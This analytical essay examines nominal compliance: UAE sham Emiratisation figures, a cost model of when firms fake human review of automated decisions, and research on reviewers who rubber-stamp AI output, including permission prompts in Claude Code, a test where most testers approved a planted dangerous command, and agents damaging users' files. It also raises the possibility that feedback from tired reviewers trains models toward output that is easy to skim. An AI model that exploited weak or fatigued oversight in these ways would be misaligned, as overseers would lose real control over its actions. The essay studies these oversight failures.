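The UAE has published more figures on nominal hiring than Saudi Arabia has, but they are hard to compare. Some count firms, others count citizens or cases, and the early ones are running totals.

Dubai Eye 103.8's *565 companies caught faking Emiratisation* reported that the ministry had found 824 nominal hires at 565 firms between mid-2022 and some point in 2023. The ministry's definition of a nominal hire included an Emirati rehired by the same firm so that it could claim benefits for a new employee. Al Khaleej's *113 Companies Referred to Prosecutors over Sham Emiratisation* (2023) put the total at 894 firms and 1,267 citizens by late November. The total rose to 1,202 firms and 1,963 citizens by March 2024.

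The later figures cover separate periods. *Number of Sham Emiratisation Firms Falls 34.5% in 2025* (Khalil, 2026), an Arabic-language report based on ministry statistics, gives 1,037 firms for 2024 and 679 for 2025. The ministry detected 405 cases in the first half of 2025, and Al Amir reports 377 cases at 266 firms in the first half of 2026. The number of firms therefore fell from about 86 a month in 2024 to 57 a month in 2025 and 44 a month in the first half of 2026.

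| Period | Firms | Citizens or cases | Firms per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 to March 2024 | 1,202 | 1,963 | 57 |
| 2024 | 1,037 | not given | 86 |
| 2025 | 679 | 405 (first half only) | 57 |
| First half of 2026 | 266 | 377 | 44 |

The number of offending firms fell by 34.5 percent between 2024 and 2025, as the ministry said, but this only returned the monthly figure to its level before 2024. The 2024 figure was unusually high, either because more firms broke the rules or because inspectors caught more of them. The 2026 figure is the first to be clearly below the earlier level.

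The number of cases fell by only 7 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. This is compatible with the larger fall in the number of firms because the two comparisons cover different periods. In 2026 there were about 1.4 cases per firm. If the ratio was the same a year earlier, the 405 cases in the first half of 2025 came from roughly 285 firms, which leaves nearly 400 of that year's 679 firms for the second half. The number of firms would then have dropped sharply between 2024 and early 2025, risen, and dropped again, which is less encouraging than a steady decline.

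Two other reported declines are easy to confuse with these. Al Bayan's *Human Resources and Emiratisation* (2026) reports a 15 percent fall in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers firms that broke any labour-market rule, not just Emiratisation rules. A headline in Gulf News, where Al Amir writes, reported a 62 percent fall in fake Emiratisation cases. None of the comparisons above produces that number, so it presumably uses a different period or unit.

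Most of the firms involved had only one or two nominal hires. That is consistent with the initial targets, under which a firm with 50 skilled employees had to make 2 percent of them Emirati, or one person. But one company received a fine of 10 million dirhams over 113 fictitious posts. That is about 88,500 dirhams per post, which is within the ordinary range, since firms faced fines of up to 100,000 dirhams in 2023, according to Arabian Business' *UAE firms face $27,200 fine over fake Emiratisation*. In November 2023 the ministry referred 113 firms (the same number by coincidence) to prosecutors, 98 for nominal hiring and 15 for getting around the targets in other ways.

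### Why detected cases do not measure prevalence

The number of cases an inspectorate finds depends on how many exist and on how good it is at finding them. If N is the number of nominal hires and q is the share that inspectors detect, the number of detected cases is

D = N × q.

If inspectors find 400 cases, they could be detecting 10 percent of 4,000 nominal hires or 1 percent of 40,000. A fall in D could mean that firms have stopped cheating, that inspectors have turned to other work, or that firms have learned to leave fewer traces. The rise in 2024 could reflect more cheating, better detection, or both.

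The ministry plausibly attributes the decline in 2025 to its field inspections and digital monitoring. But better monitoring could raise or lower the number of cases, because it should deter some firms and catch a larger share of those that continue. According to Khalil, the ministry's test of a real job requires a wage, work and subordination, meaning that the employee is under the employer's direction. Digital systems can check the wage far more easily than the other two, so they are likely to catch careless firms but may miss those that pay on time and collect the refund in cash.

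The Saudi figure of 14.8 percent is no better as an estimate, because the ministry chose those cases on suspicion, and the rate among suspected cases is weak evidence about everyone else. To measure prevalence, inspectors would need to visit a random sample of registered citizens at work, including those at firms with clean records, and ask what each person had done that week.

### Who does the counting

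MoHRE has continued to describe nominal hiring as limited while the number of cases has risen and fallen. Al Nassi called it "quite limited" in October 2024, the year with the most offending firms, and the ministry used nearly the same words in August 2025 and September 2026.

The published numbers are small. According to a headline linked from Al Amir's report, more than 190,000 Emiratis work in the private sector, so the 377 cases from early 2026 are about 0.2 percent of them. If inspectors found one nominal hire in ten, the true share would be about 2 percent, which many people would still call limited. But nobody has published an estimate of how many nominal hires inspectors miss.

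The ministry also has an interest in how much nominal hiring is found, because it may have previously counted each nominal hire as a success. It enforces the targets, gives compliant firms 80 percent discounts on its fees and priority in government procurement, and then inspects firms and announces the results. In June 2026, it reminded firms with 50 or more employees of the deadline at the end of that month and warned them against nominal hiring in the same statement, according to Emarat Al Youm's *Ministry Warns of Sham Emiratisation in the Private Sector* (2026).

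This is not evidence of bad faith. MoHRE could have hidden the problem by publishing nothing, but it has released case numbers since 2023, sent firms to prosecutors and taken back money. Still, officials in this position could easily stop looking once the numbers seemed low enough. A household survey by another agency would be a better check. It could ask citizens what they had done at work in the past week, and nominal hires would have less reason to lie if their answers could not lead to a penalty or affect any firm's quota.

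## When does it pay to comply only on paper?

A firm that fakes compliance saves money every day and pays a penalty only if it gets caught. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, gave economists a standard way to analyse such choices. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Offenders can have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Two insurers with equally decent managers may therefore respond differently to the same review rule if real review costs one of them far more.

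### The cost gap and the expected penalty

Suppose a firm makes N automated decisions a year, and the law requires a person to review each one. Five quantities determine whether nominal review is cheaper:

- c is the cost of really reviewing one decision;
- n is the cost of nominally reviewing it;
- b is what the firm gains, on average per decision, from the errors that real review catches;
- p is the chance that somebody detects the nominal review;
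- F is everything the firm then loses, including fines, damages and customers.

Real review costs the firm N(c − b) in total. Nominal review costs Nn, plus an expected penalty of pF. Paper compliance therefore pays when

N(c − n − b) > pF.

The firm's own benefit from catching errors, b, offsets part of the cost gap, c − n. If the software gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, a real reviewer catches half of those errors, and each catch is worth $100 to the firm, then b is 0.02 × 0.5 × $100, or $1 per decision.

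The $100 is the value to the firm, which can differ greatly from the value to the person affected. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a $5,000 operation keeps the $5,000 unless the patient appeals or sues. For that insurer, b could be negative, which would give the insurer a reason to prefer nominal review even if real review were free.

In this formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction matters more, and that none of the prominent theories explained why. One likely reason, for firms, is that they cannot pay more than they own. A manager may also expect to leave before an inspector arrives. But raising the chance of detection requires more inspectors, whereas a legislature can raise the fine at almost no cost.

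### What a nominal hire costs in the UAE

The UAE publishes most of the prices needed to work out a real case. A company with 50 or more employees that misses its Emiratisation target must pay a contribution for each missing Emirati. Reports from 2026 put this at either 108,000 or 120,000 dirhams a year, depending on which year's targets they cover. MoHRE's *Ministerial Resolution No. 279 of 2022* set the contribution at 6,000 dirhams a month from January 2023, rising by 1,000 each year. Ata, in *Dh108,000 fine per unfilled job*, reports the annual charge for posts left unfilled under the 2025 targets, which works out at 9,000 a month. Ahmed, in *MoHRE warns UAE firms ahead of Emiratisation deadline*, reports a charge of 10,000 a month, or 120,000 a year, for the 2026 targets.

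A firm can avoid the 120,000-dirham contribution by registering a citizen who does no work. The minimum wage for Emiratis in private firms rose to 6,000 dirhams a month in January 2026, or 72,000 a year, according to EY's *UAE raises minimum salary for Emirati employees in the private sector* (2026). Since July, Emiratis paid less than the minimum have not counted toward the target. According to the UAE Government's *Emiratis' employment in the private sector*, the employer must also pay a pension contribution of 12.5 percent of the salary, which adds 9,000 dirhams a year. A nominal hire who keeps the whole wage therefore costs 81,000 dirhams a year, 39,000 less than the 120,000 the firm avoids.

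The firm saves much more if the citizen hands part of the wage back. The young Saudis in Al-Marzouq's report returned three quarters of theirs. If an Emirati did the same, the firm would pay 18,000 dirhams in wages and 9,000 in pension contributions, and save 93,000. The 3,500-dirham brokers' commission that Al-Hammadi reports makes little difference to this saving.

*Cabinet Regulation No. (43) of 2025* (UAE Cabinet, 2025) sets a fine of 20,000 to 100,000 dirhams per worker for nominal hires. The firm must also refund any Nafis benefits the citizen received. This amount varies by case, and the calculation below excludes it.

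MoHRE's earlier *Ministerial Resolution No. 296 of 2023 Establishing Criteria for Imposing Administrative Fines* (2023) made the penalty considerably larger by also requiring a firm to pay the contributions it had avoided during the years of faking. The Cabinet has since repealed the law on which that resolution rested, but the UAE Government website still referred readers to the resolution in January 2026, so it is unclear whether firms still owe these contributions. The table shows the result with and without them. Faking stops paying when the chance of detection reaches the firm's saving divided by the penalty.

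| Penalty for one nominal hire over one year | Break-even detection rate if the citizen keeps the wage | Break-even detection rate if the citizen returns three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 dirhams (minimum fine) | None | None |
| 100,000 dirhams (maximum fine) | 39% | 93% |
| 140,000 dirhams (minimum fine plus contribution) | 28% | 66% |
| 220,000 dirhams (maximum fine plus contribution) | 18% | 42% |

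In this calculation, the minimum fine alone would not deter the firm from complying only on paper, because the firm would still save money even if inspectors caught it every year.

The table assumes that the firm would otherwise pay the contribution, but some firms could comply honestly for less. Suppose a firm could employ an Emirati who costs 100,000 dirhams a year, including a desk and supervision, and does work worth 40,000. This real employee would cost a net 60,000 dirhams, less than a nominal hire who keeps his wage. A nominal hire who returned three quarters of his wage would still be cheaper, but only by 33,000 dirhams, so the maximum fine would deter the firm at a detection rate of 33 percent instead of 93 percent.

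Nobody knows the actual detection rate. The 377 cases that Al Amir reports for the first half of 2026 suggest about 750 a year. If those were 39 percent of all nominal hires, the country would have only about 1,900 nominal hires, or 1 percent of the Emiratis in private firms. If there were 10,000, the detection rate would be about 7.5 percent, below every figure in the table.

Firms may still fear other consequences more than the fine. The Cabinet's regulation allows the authorities to refer both the firm and the citizen to prosecutors, and Ata reports that the ministry can downgrade a company's classification. But the chairman of the council that runs Nafis can waive a fine or let the firm pay in instalments. The fines are also oddly proportioned, since a firm that cuts or reclassifies its staff to lower its target owes 100,000 dirhams for a first offence, five times the minimum for one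 nominal hire.

### A million automated decisions

No comparable set of prices exists for human review, so these figures are illustrative. A firm makes a million automated decisions a year and pays its reviewers $60 an hour. A real review takes ten minutes and costs $10, while a nominal one takes ten seconds and costs about $0.17. As in the earlier example, catching errors through real review is worth $1 per decision to the firm.

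Real review would take about 167,000 hours a year, or 83 full-time reviewers working 2,000 hours each. Nominal review would take fewer than two. After subtracting the value of the errors caught, the firm saves

$10 − $0.17 − $1 = $8.83 per decision,

or $8.83 million a year. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, a single penalty would have to exceed $8.83 million ÷ 0.05, or about $177 million, to make real review the cheaper choice. That is $177 for each decision, nearly eighteen times what a real review costs.

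Few firms could face a fine that large if the law limited fines to a share of turnover. If the limit were 3 percent, only a company with annual turnover of at least $5.9 billion could owe $177 million. A company with a turnover of $500 million would risk at most $15 million, so the chance of detection would have to reach 59 percent to deter that company. Under the EU's AI Act, poor human oversight of a hiring or credit system will carry no fine until the duties begin in December 2027, though other laws, such as the GDPR, may apply sooner.

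Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that real review often will not become cheaper as software gets better at preparing cases. They distinguish narrow AI, which produces something like a risk score, from general-purpose AI, which can write a whole assessment. A police officer can compare a score with what she knows about the case. But to check a written assessment properly, they argue, she has to work out the correct analysis herself, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Suppose she receives a two-page summary of a 200-page file. She can quickly look up the statements it quotes, but she would have to read the file to notice that it left out an important witness.

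Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation gets the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight. They argue this without measuring it, and the conclusion is too strong for tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce, such as finding the right clause in a contract. Where it holds, a firm that bought the software to save staff time can save that time only by making its review nominal.

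### Volume, accuracy and competition

A firm saves more from nominal review as it makes more decisions, while a fixed fine stays the same. With the same costs and a 5 percent chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter nominal review is $1.77 million for a firm that makes 10,000 decisions a year and $17.7 billion for one that makes 100 million. A legislature can correct for this by fining firms per decision. The number of decisions then cancels out of the inequality, so $177 per decision is enough for a firm of any size. The UAE's fines work this way because they apply per worker.

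More accurate software gives the firm less reason of its own to review decisions. If errors fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, b would fall from $1 to $0.10, and the necessary penalty would rise only modestly, from $177 million to $195 million, because b was already small. At an error rate of 20 percent, however, b would be $10, slightly more than the cost gap, and the firm would review its decisions without any law. A firm may therefore check unreliable software carefully by choice and lose interest as the software improves. The public also loses less from each skipped review as the software improves, particularly if it becomes more accurate than its reviewers. Skipped reviews remain worrying where errors become rare but are still very harmful.

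Competition can add to the pressure. Suppose a rival insurer switches to nominal review and lowers its premiums, and the firm would lose $5 million in profit by continuing to review properly. Its total gain from switching would then be $13.83 million, and the penalty needed to deter it would rise to $277 million. Customers might reward the more careful insurer if they could recognise it, but people choosing a health plan cannot see how long an insurer's doctors spend on each refusal.

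Saudi exporters faced a similar problem. They had to meet Nitaqat quotas while many of their foreign rivals did not, and some stopped exporting. This reflects the cost of compliance in general and does not show that competition led any firm to fake compliance.

Nominal review may also become safer for each firm as more firms adopt it. Suppose a regulator can investigate five firms a year and chooses them from tips that correctly identify offenders. With ten offenders, each has a 50 percent chance of being investigated, and a penalty of about $18 million is enough to deter the firm in the example. With 100 offenders, the chance is 5 percent and the necessary penalty is $177 million. A $50 million fine would therefore keep firms complying in an industry where nearly all already did, but would not end nominal review where it was already normal. Random inspections would avoid this problem, because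 a firm's chance of being inspected would not depend on how many others were cheating.

### How far the Gulf comparison holds

The inequality applies to job quotas and review rules alike, but the quantities in it can differ.

The quotas were meant to create employment, so a nominal hire who keeps his wage at least gets the income the government wanted him to have. Few review rules exist mainly to create jobs, so paper compliance usually defeats more of their purpose. A regulator of automated decisions also has less to gain from a large number of reviewers than a labour ministry has from a large number of registered citizens, so it may be more willing to question what the reviewers do.

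Nominal review should be easier to detect than nominal hiring in one respect, because it happens on a computer. A reviewer's software can record when she opened a file, how long she kept it open and what she changed. If the records show 480 approvals in a day and no medical files opened, the inspector has strong evidence without visiting the firm. Raising the chance of detection from 5 to 50 percent would cut the necessary penalty in the example from $177 million to less than $18 million. But the firm usually holds these records, and a reviewer can leave a file open while she does something else.

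Complaints are also more likely, both from people whose claims the insurer wrongly refused and from the reviewers themselves. Unlike a nominal hire, a nominal reviewer has to work through hundreds of cases a day, so she has a motive to report her employer, although she could lose her job.

Complaints become less useful to a regulator as software improves, because fewer people have anything to complain about. In the example, an error rate of 2 percent produces 20,000 wrong decisions, half of which a real reviewer would have caught. Nominal review therefore harms 10,000 people. If each has an independent chance r of exposing the firm, and H is the number of people harmed, the chance of detection is

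p = 1 − (1 − r)^H.

With r at one in 100,000, p is about 9.5 percent and the necessary penalty is $93 million. If errors fall to 0.2 percent, only 1,000 people are harmed, p drops to 1 percent and the necessary penalty rises to nearly $1 billion, almost entirely because fewer people could complain. But with 90 percent fewer people harmed, a legislature might reasonably decide that the rule no longer justifies such a penalty.

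Complaints also do little to deter small firms. A firm that makes 10,000 decisions a year at the original error rate would harm 100 people and have a 0.1 percent chance of being caught. Faking review would save it only $88,000, but the penalty needed to deter it would still be about $88 million, which is more than it could pay.

A firm can often move review abroad, but it cannot fill a quota for citizens with foreigners. Moving review abroad could make real review more attractive. If equally good reviewers cost $12 an hour, a real review would cost $2 and a nominal one about $0.03. Because the errors caught by a real review are worth $1 to the firm, faking it would save only $0.97 per decision, and a penalty of $19 million would be enough to deter faking at a 5 percent chance of detection. But a regulator may find it harder to question reviewers in another country, and if the chance of detection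 fell to 1 percent, the necessary penalty would be $97 million. Reviewers who know less about local law or medicine would probably also catch fewer errors, which would lower b. A law that requires a locally licensed physician limits the savings from moving review abroad, so the cost gap between real and nominal review stays wide.

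## Why do human reviewers come to approve almost everything?

Review can become nominal even when a firm did not choose that to save money. A firm may hire a competent reviewer who checks every case at first but, a few months later, approves nearly all of them at a glance. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) includes a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which users often did not notice their own lapses in oversight. A nominal reviewer may believe that she is reviewing, unlike a nominal hire in the Gulf, who knows that he does no work.

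### What a low override rate can mean

Some of the best recent data come from programmers who use AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

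The figure sounds damning, but most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful user would have approved those too. Override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If e is the software's error rate, h the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns, her override rate is

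e × h + (1 − e) × f.

The table applies this to four imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct decisions overturned (of 9,900) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Good but fallible | 70 | 30 | 1% |
| Overrides 100 cases at random | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The perfect reviewer's override rate is the same as that of the reviewer who overrides cases at random, and only one percentage point higher than that of the one who approves everything. Even that difference is hard to see in a small sample. An inspector who looked at 200 of the perfect reviewer's decisions would have a 13 percent chance of finding no overrides, because the sample might contain no errors.

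A falling override rate is also ambiguous. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people may disagree with an agent less often because they have become more acquiescent, rather than because the agent has improved. But sometimes the agent has improved. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* attributes this increase partly to users' growing trust and partly to improvements in the product.

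Nobody can tell a good reviewer from a bad one without knowing which decisions were wrong. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic therefore replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, if ordinary users were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve more than half of such commands. The testers also added little to the automated check, refusing only six commands that it would have allowed.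 The software developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is safer than constant requests for approval, but notes that it missed 11 percent of the commands.

### Too many cases

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. Total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

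The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. But the total number of pull requests had tripled, which implies that the number with written comments rose by about two thirds. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. People seem to have kept up their usual amount of careful review and approved most of the extra changes without comment.

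It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review, which grew from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests, may have caught what people no longer looked for. It is also possible that human reviewers had never caught many serious errors. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss some defects and capture little of how easy the code will be to maintain.

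*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

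AI agents can produce approval requests even faster than they produce code changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and describes sessions with hundreds of requests. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

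### Seeing the machine's answer first

A reviewer with plenty of time may still give too much weight to the software's recommendation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured this automation bias by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

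The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced. The radiologists never rated the scans unaided, so part of each difference may come from correct suggestions helping them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to hospitals, since no real AI system was involved. A product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably soon lose its users' trust.

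Wrong suggestions can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers went from finding 71 percent of cancers to finding 39 percent when the AI missed them. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63 percent of the time without AI, but only 23 percent of the time with it. The very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the figures are less certain than the contrast suggests.

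Doctors also overlook errors in text. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit the drafts before "sending" them, but on average they failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. In a survey, 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

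### Too little information or knowledge

Some requests give the reviewer almost nothing to judge. An agent may ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its reports to uninformative requests like this one. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely a matter of taste, but a plan at least describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can evaluate.

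Reviewers also need to know how to use the information they have. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They planted several kinds of error in the figures. Participants caught 82 percent of simple mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that broke the rules about which figures counted, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

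The insurer's software in the earlier example made this harder kind of mistake. A reviewer who checked only the patient's name, the dates and the procedure code would find nothing wrong with the refusal. The reviewer would have to understand the scanned letter about physiotherapy to see the error. Relins and Birks add that general-purpose AI can write a fluent rationale for almost any conclusion, which gives the reviewer only the appearance of an explanation.

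### The cost of disagreeing

Approving a decision often takes one click, while rejecting it may require a written reason, a correction or a conversation with a manager. If a doctor has eight minutes for each case and an override takes 30, each override uses the time allotted to almost four cases. A doctor who is already behind has good reason to approve the software's decision when she is unsure.

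Beck and colleagues tested a mild form of this asymmetry. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra task made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but the effect was small. They were also less likely to mark correct figures as wrong. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but this difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent.

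The extra effort seems to have discouraged both justified and unjustified objections. For greenhouse-gas figures, the two effects roughly cancelled out. They might not cancel out in health insurance, because a patient loses far more from a wrongful refusal than the insurer does from an unnecessary payment.

People behave differently when they can easily ignore the software. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York who could use AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. A doctor who dislikes a draft can write her own reply, as she did before, but if a reviewer does nothing about a wrong recommendation, it often takes effect.

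A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree. This is difficult to study in a laboratory because volunteers have no manager to displease. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, a target could discourage disagreement without anyone forbidding it. The company counted merged pull requests, so a reviewer who held up a colleague's change made the target harder to reach and got no credit towards it for finding a mistake. People who supervise their own AI agents have a similar conflict, because they want the agent to finish the task. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that the person who reviews an agent's work should not benefit from its approval.

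Paying for accuracy may not be enough. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a basic payment of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was fairly generous, but most participants could expect not to win it. They may also have already been trying as hard as they could.

### Errors too rare to hold attention

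People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) showed this by having people search images for a target and varying how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes this partly to people getting used to answering "nothing there" and giving that answer too quickly.

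Studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff too. Their targets are often rarer than Wolfe's. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Better software can still let fewer errors through, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose reviewers of automated decisions missed errors at the same rates as Wolfe's participants missed targets. Among 10,000 decisions from software that is wrong half the time, they would miss 350 of 5,000 errors. If the software were wrong only 1 percent of the time, they would miss 30 of 100. The public would be much better off, but the reviewers would catch 70 errors instead of 4,650, and less reliably. These numbers are rough, because reading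 a claim file differs from searching an image.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, such as making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets improved only when participants had short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had answered correctly. This remedy also led to more false alarms.

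In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did. Outside the laboratory, a reviewer may not learn that she missed something. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest that users rely on AI more with each satisfactory result, while severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance.

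### Loss of skill

A reviewer may also lose the ability to do the work she is supposed to check. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and so is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

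The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the doctors began using AI in other examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The colonoscopy study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall.

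A more recent trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

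| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The AI had helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it but had not made them better or worse at working without it.

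Small trials can miss real effects, but the Norwegian trial's 95 percent confidence intervals exclude a loss as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. That loss, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. The trial's intervals run from 0.79 to 1.34 for the inexperienced doctors and from 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced ones. The comparison is imperfect because the studies counted different growths, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. It therefore remains unclear whether a few months with AI weaken a doctor's skill. Neither study provides much evidence about someone who reviews AI decisions for ten years, or about a new employee who never learns to do the work without AI.

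Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make AI systems harder to review. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove of their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will find less to object to. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening to reviewers at work, but if it did, override rates would fall without decisions getting better.

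### What more money would change

Firms can fix some of these problems mainly by spending money. They can hire enough reviewers to keep caseloads reasonable, and pay for training and regular practice without AI. They can also redesign their software to show what a decision would do, and to make rejecting a recommendation as quick as accepting it. Giving reviewers the authority to disagree mainly adds delays rather than wages, and managers must be willing to accept those delays.

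Spending more on review does not easily make reviewers more attentive. In Wolfe's experiments, responding more slowly or searching with a partner did not solve the problem of people missing rare targets, although a second reader who works independently may be more useful. Participants in Beck's experiment spent an average of 55 seconds both on figures they judged correctly and on figures they got wrong. Those who took longest over the whole task caught more errors, according to the statistical model, but they also rejected more correct figures.

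If the insurer with 4,800 refusals a day hires the 200 doctors needed for real review, and 1 percent of the refusals are wrong, each doctor will come across an error about once every four working days. If the doctors miss 30 percent of the errors, as Wolfe's participants did with rare targets, 14 of the day's 48 wrongful refusals will still get through. If the software improves until only 0.1 percent of refusals are wrong, each doctor will see an error about once every 42 working days, or once in roughly 1,000 cases. The insurer would then be paying 200 doctors to find fewer than five errors a day between them.

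## What happened where a human reviewer was already required?

American courts relied on human reviewers long before anyone proposed them as a check on AI. In many states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's house. To win without a trial, it submits an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims personal knowledge of the debt. In the summer of 2010, testimony by employees of GMAC Mortgage, J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo cast doubt on thousands of these affidavits. The practice soon became known as robo-signing, which the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems* describes as a small number of people signing a very large number of documents.

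### Four hundred signatures a day

Jeffrey Stephan led the team that signed foreclosure documents at GMAC, which collected payments on home loans and foreclosed on borrowers who defaulted. In *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day.

Outside lawyers drafted each affidavit and filled in the figures. Stephan's staff printed it, added his name and brought it to his cubicle. He checked the borrower's name and the sums owed against GMAC's computer system, signed the affidavit and handed it back. He did not read the other paragraphs or check the attachments, although the affidavit in the case said that a true copy of the loan note was attached. His staff then took the document to a notary without him. A court can accept an affidavit as evidence only if the person making it signs in front of the notary, according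 to the news organisation ProPublica.

Stephan estimated that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours, while an eight-hour day allowed him 72 seconds per document. Some of the documents were deeds and mortgage assignments, which may have gone faster. Even so, he could not have spent five minutes each on more than 96 affidavits in an eight-hour day.

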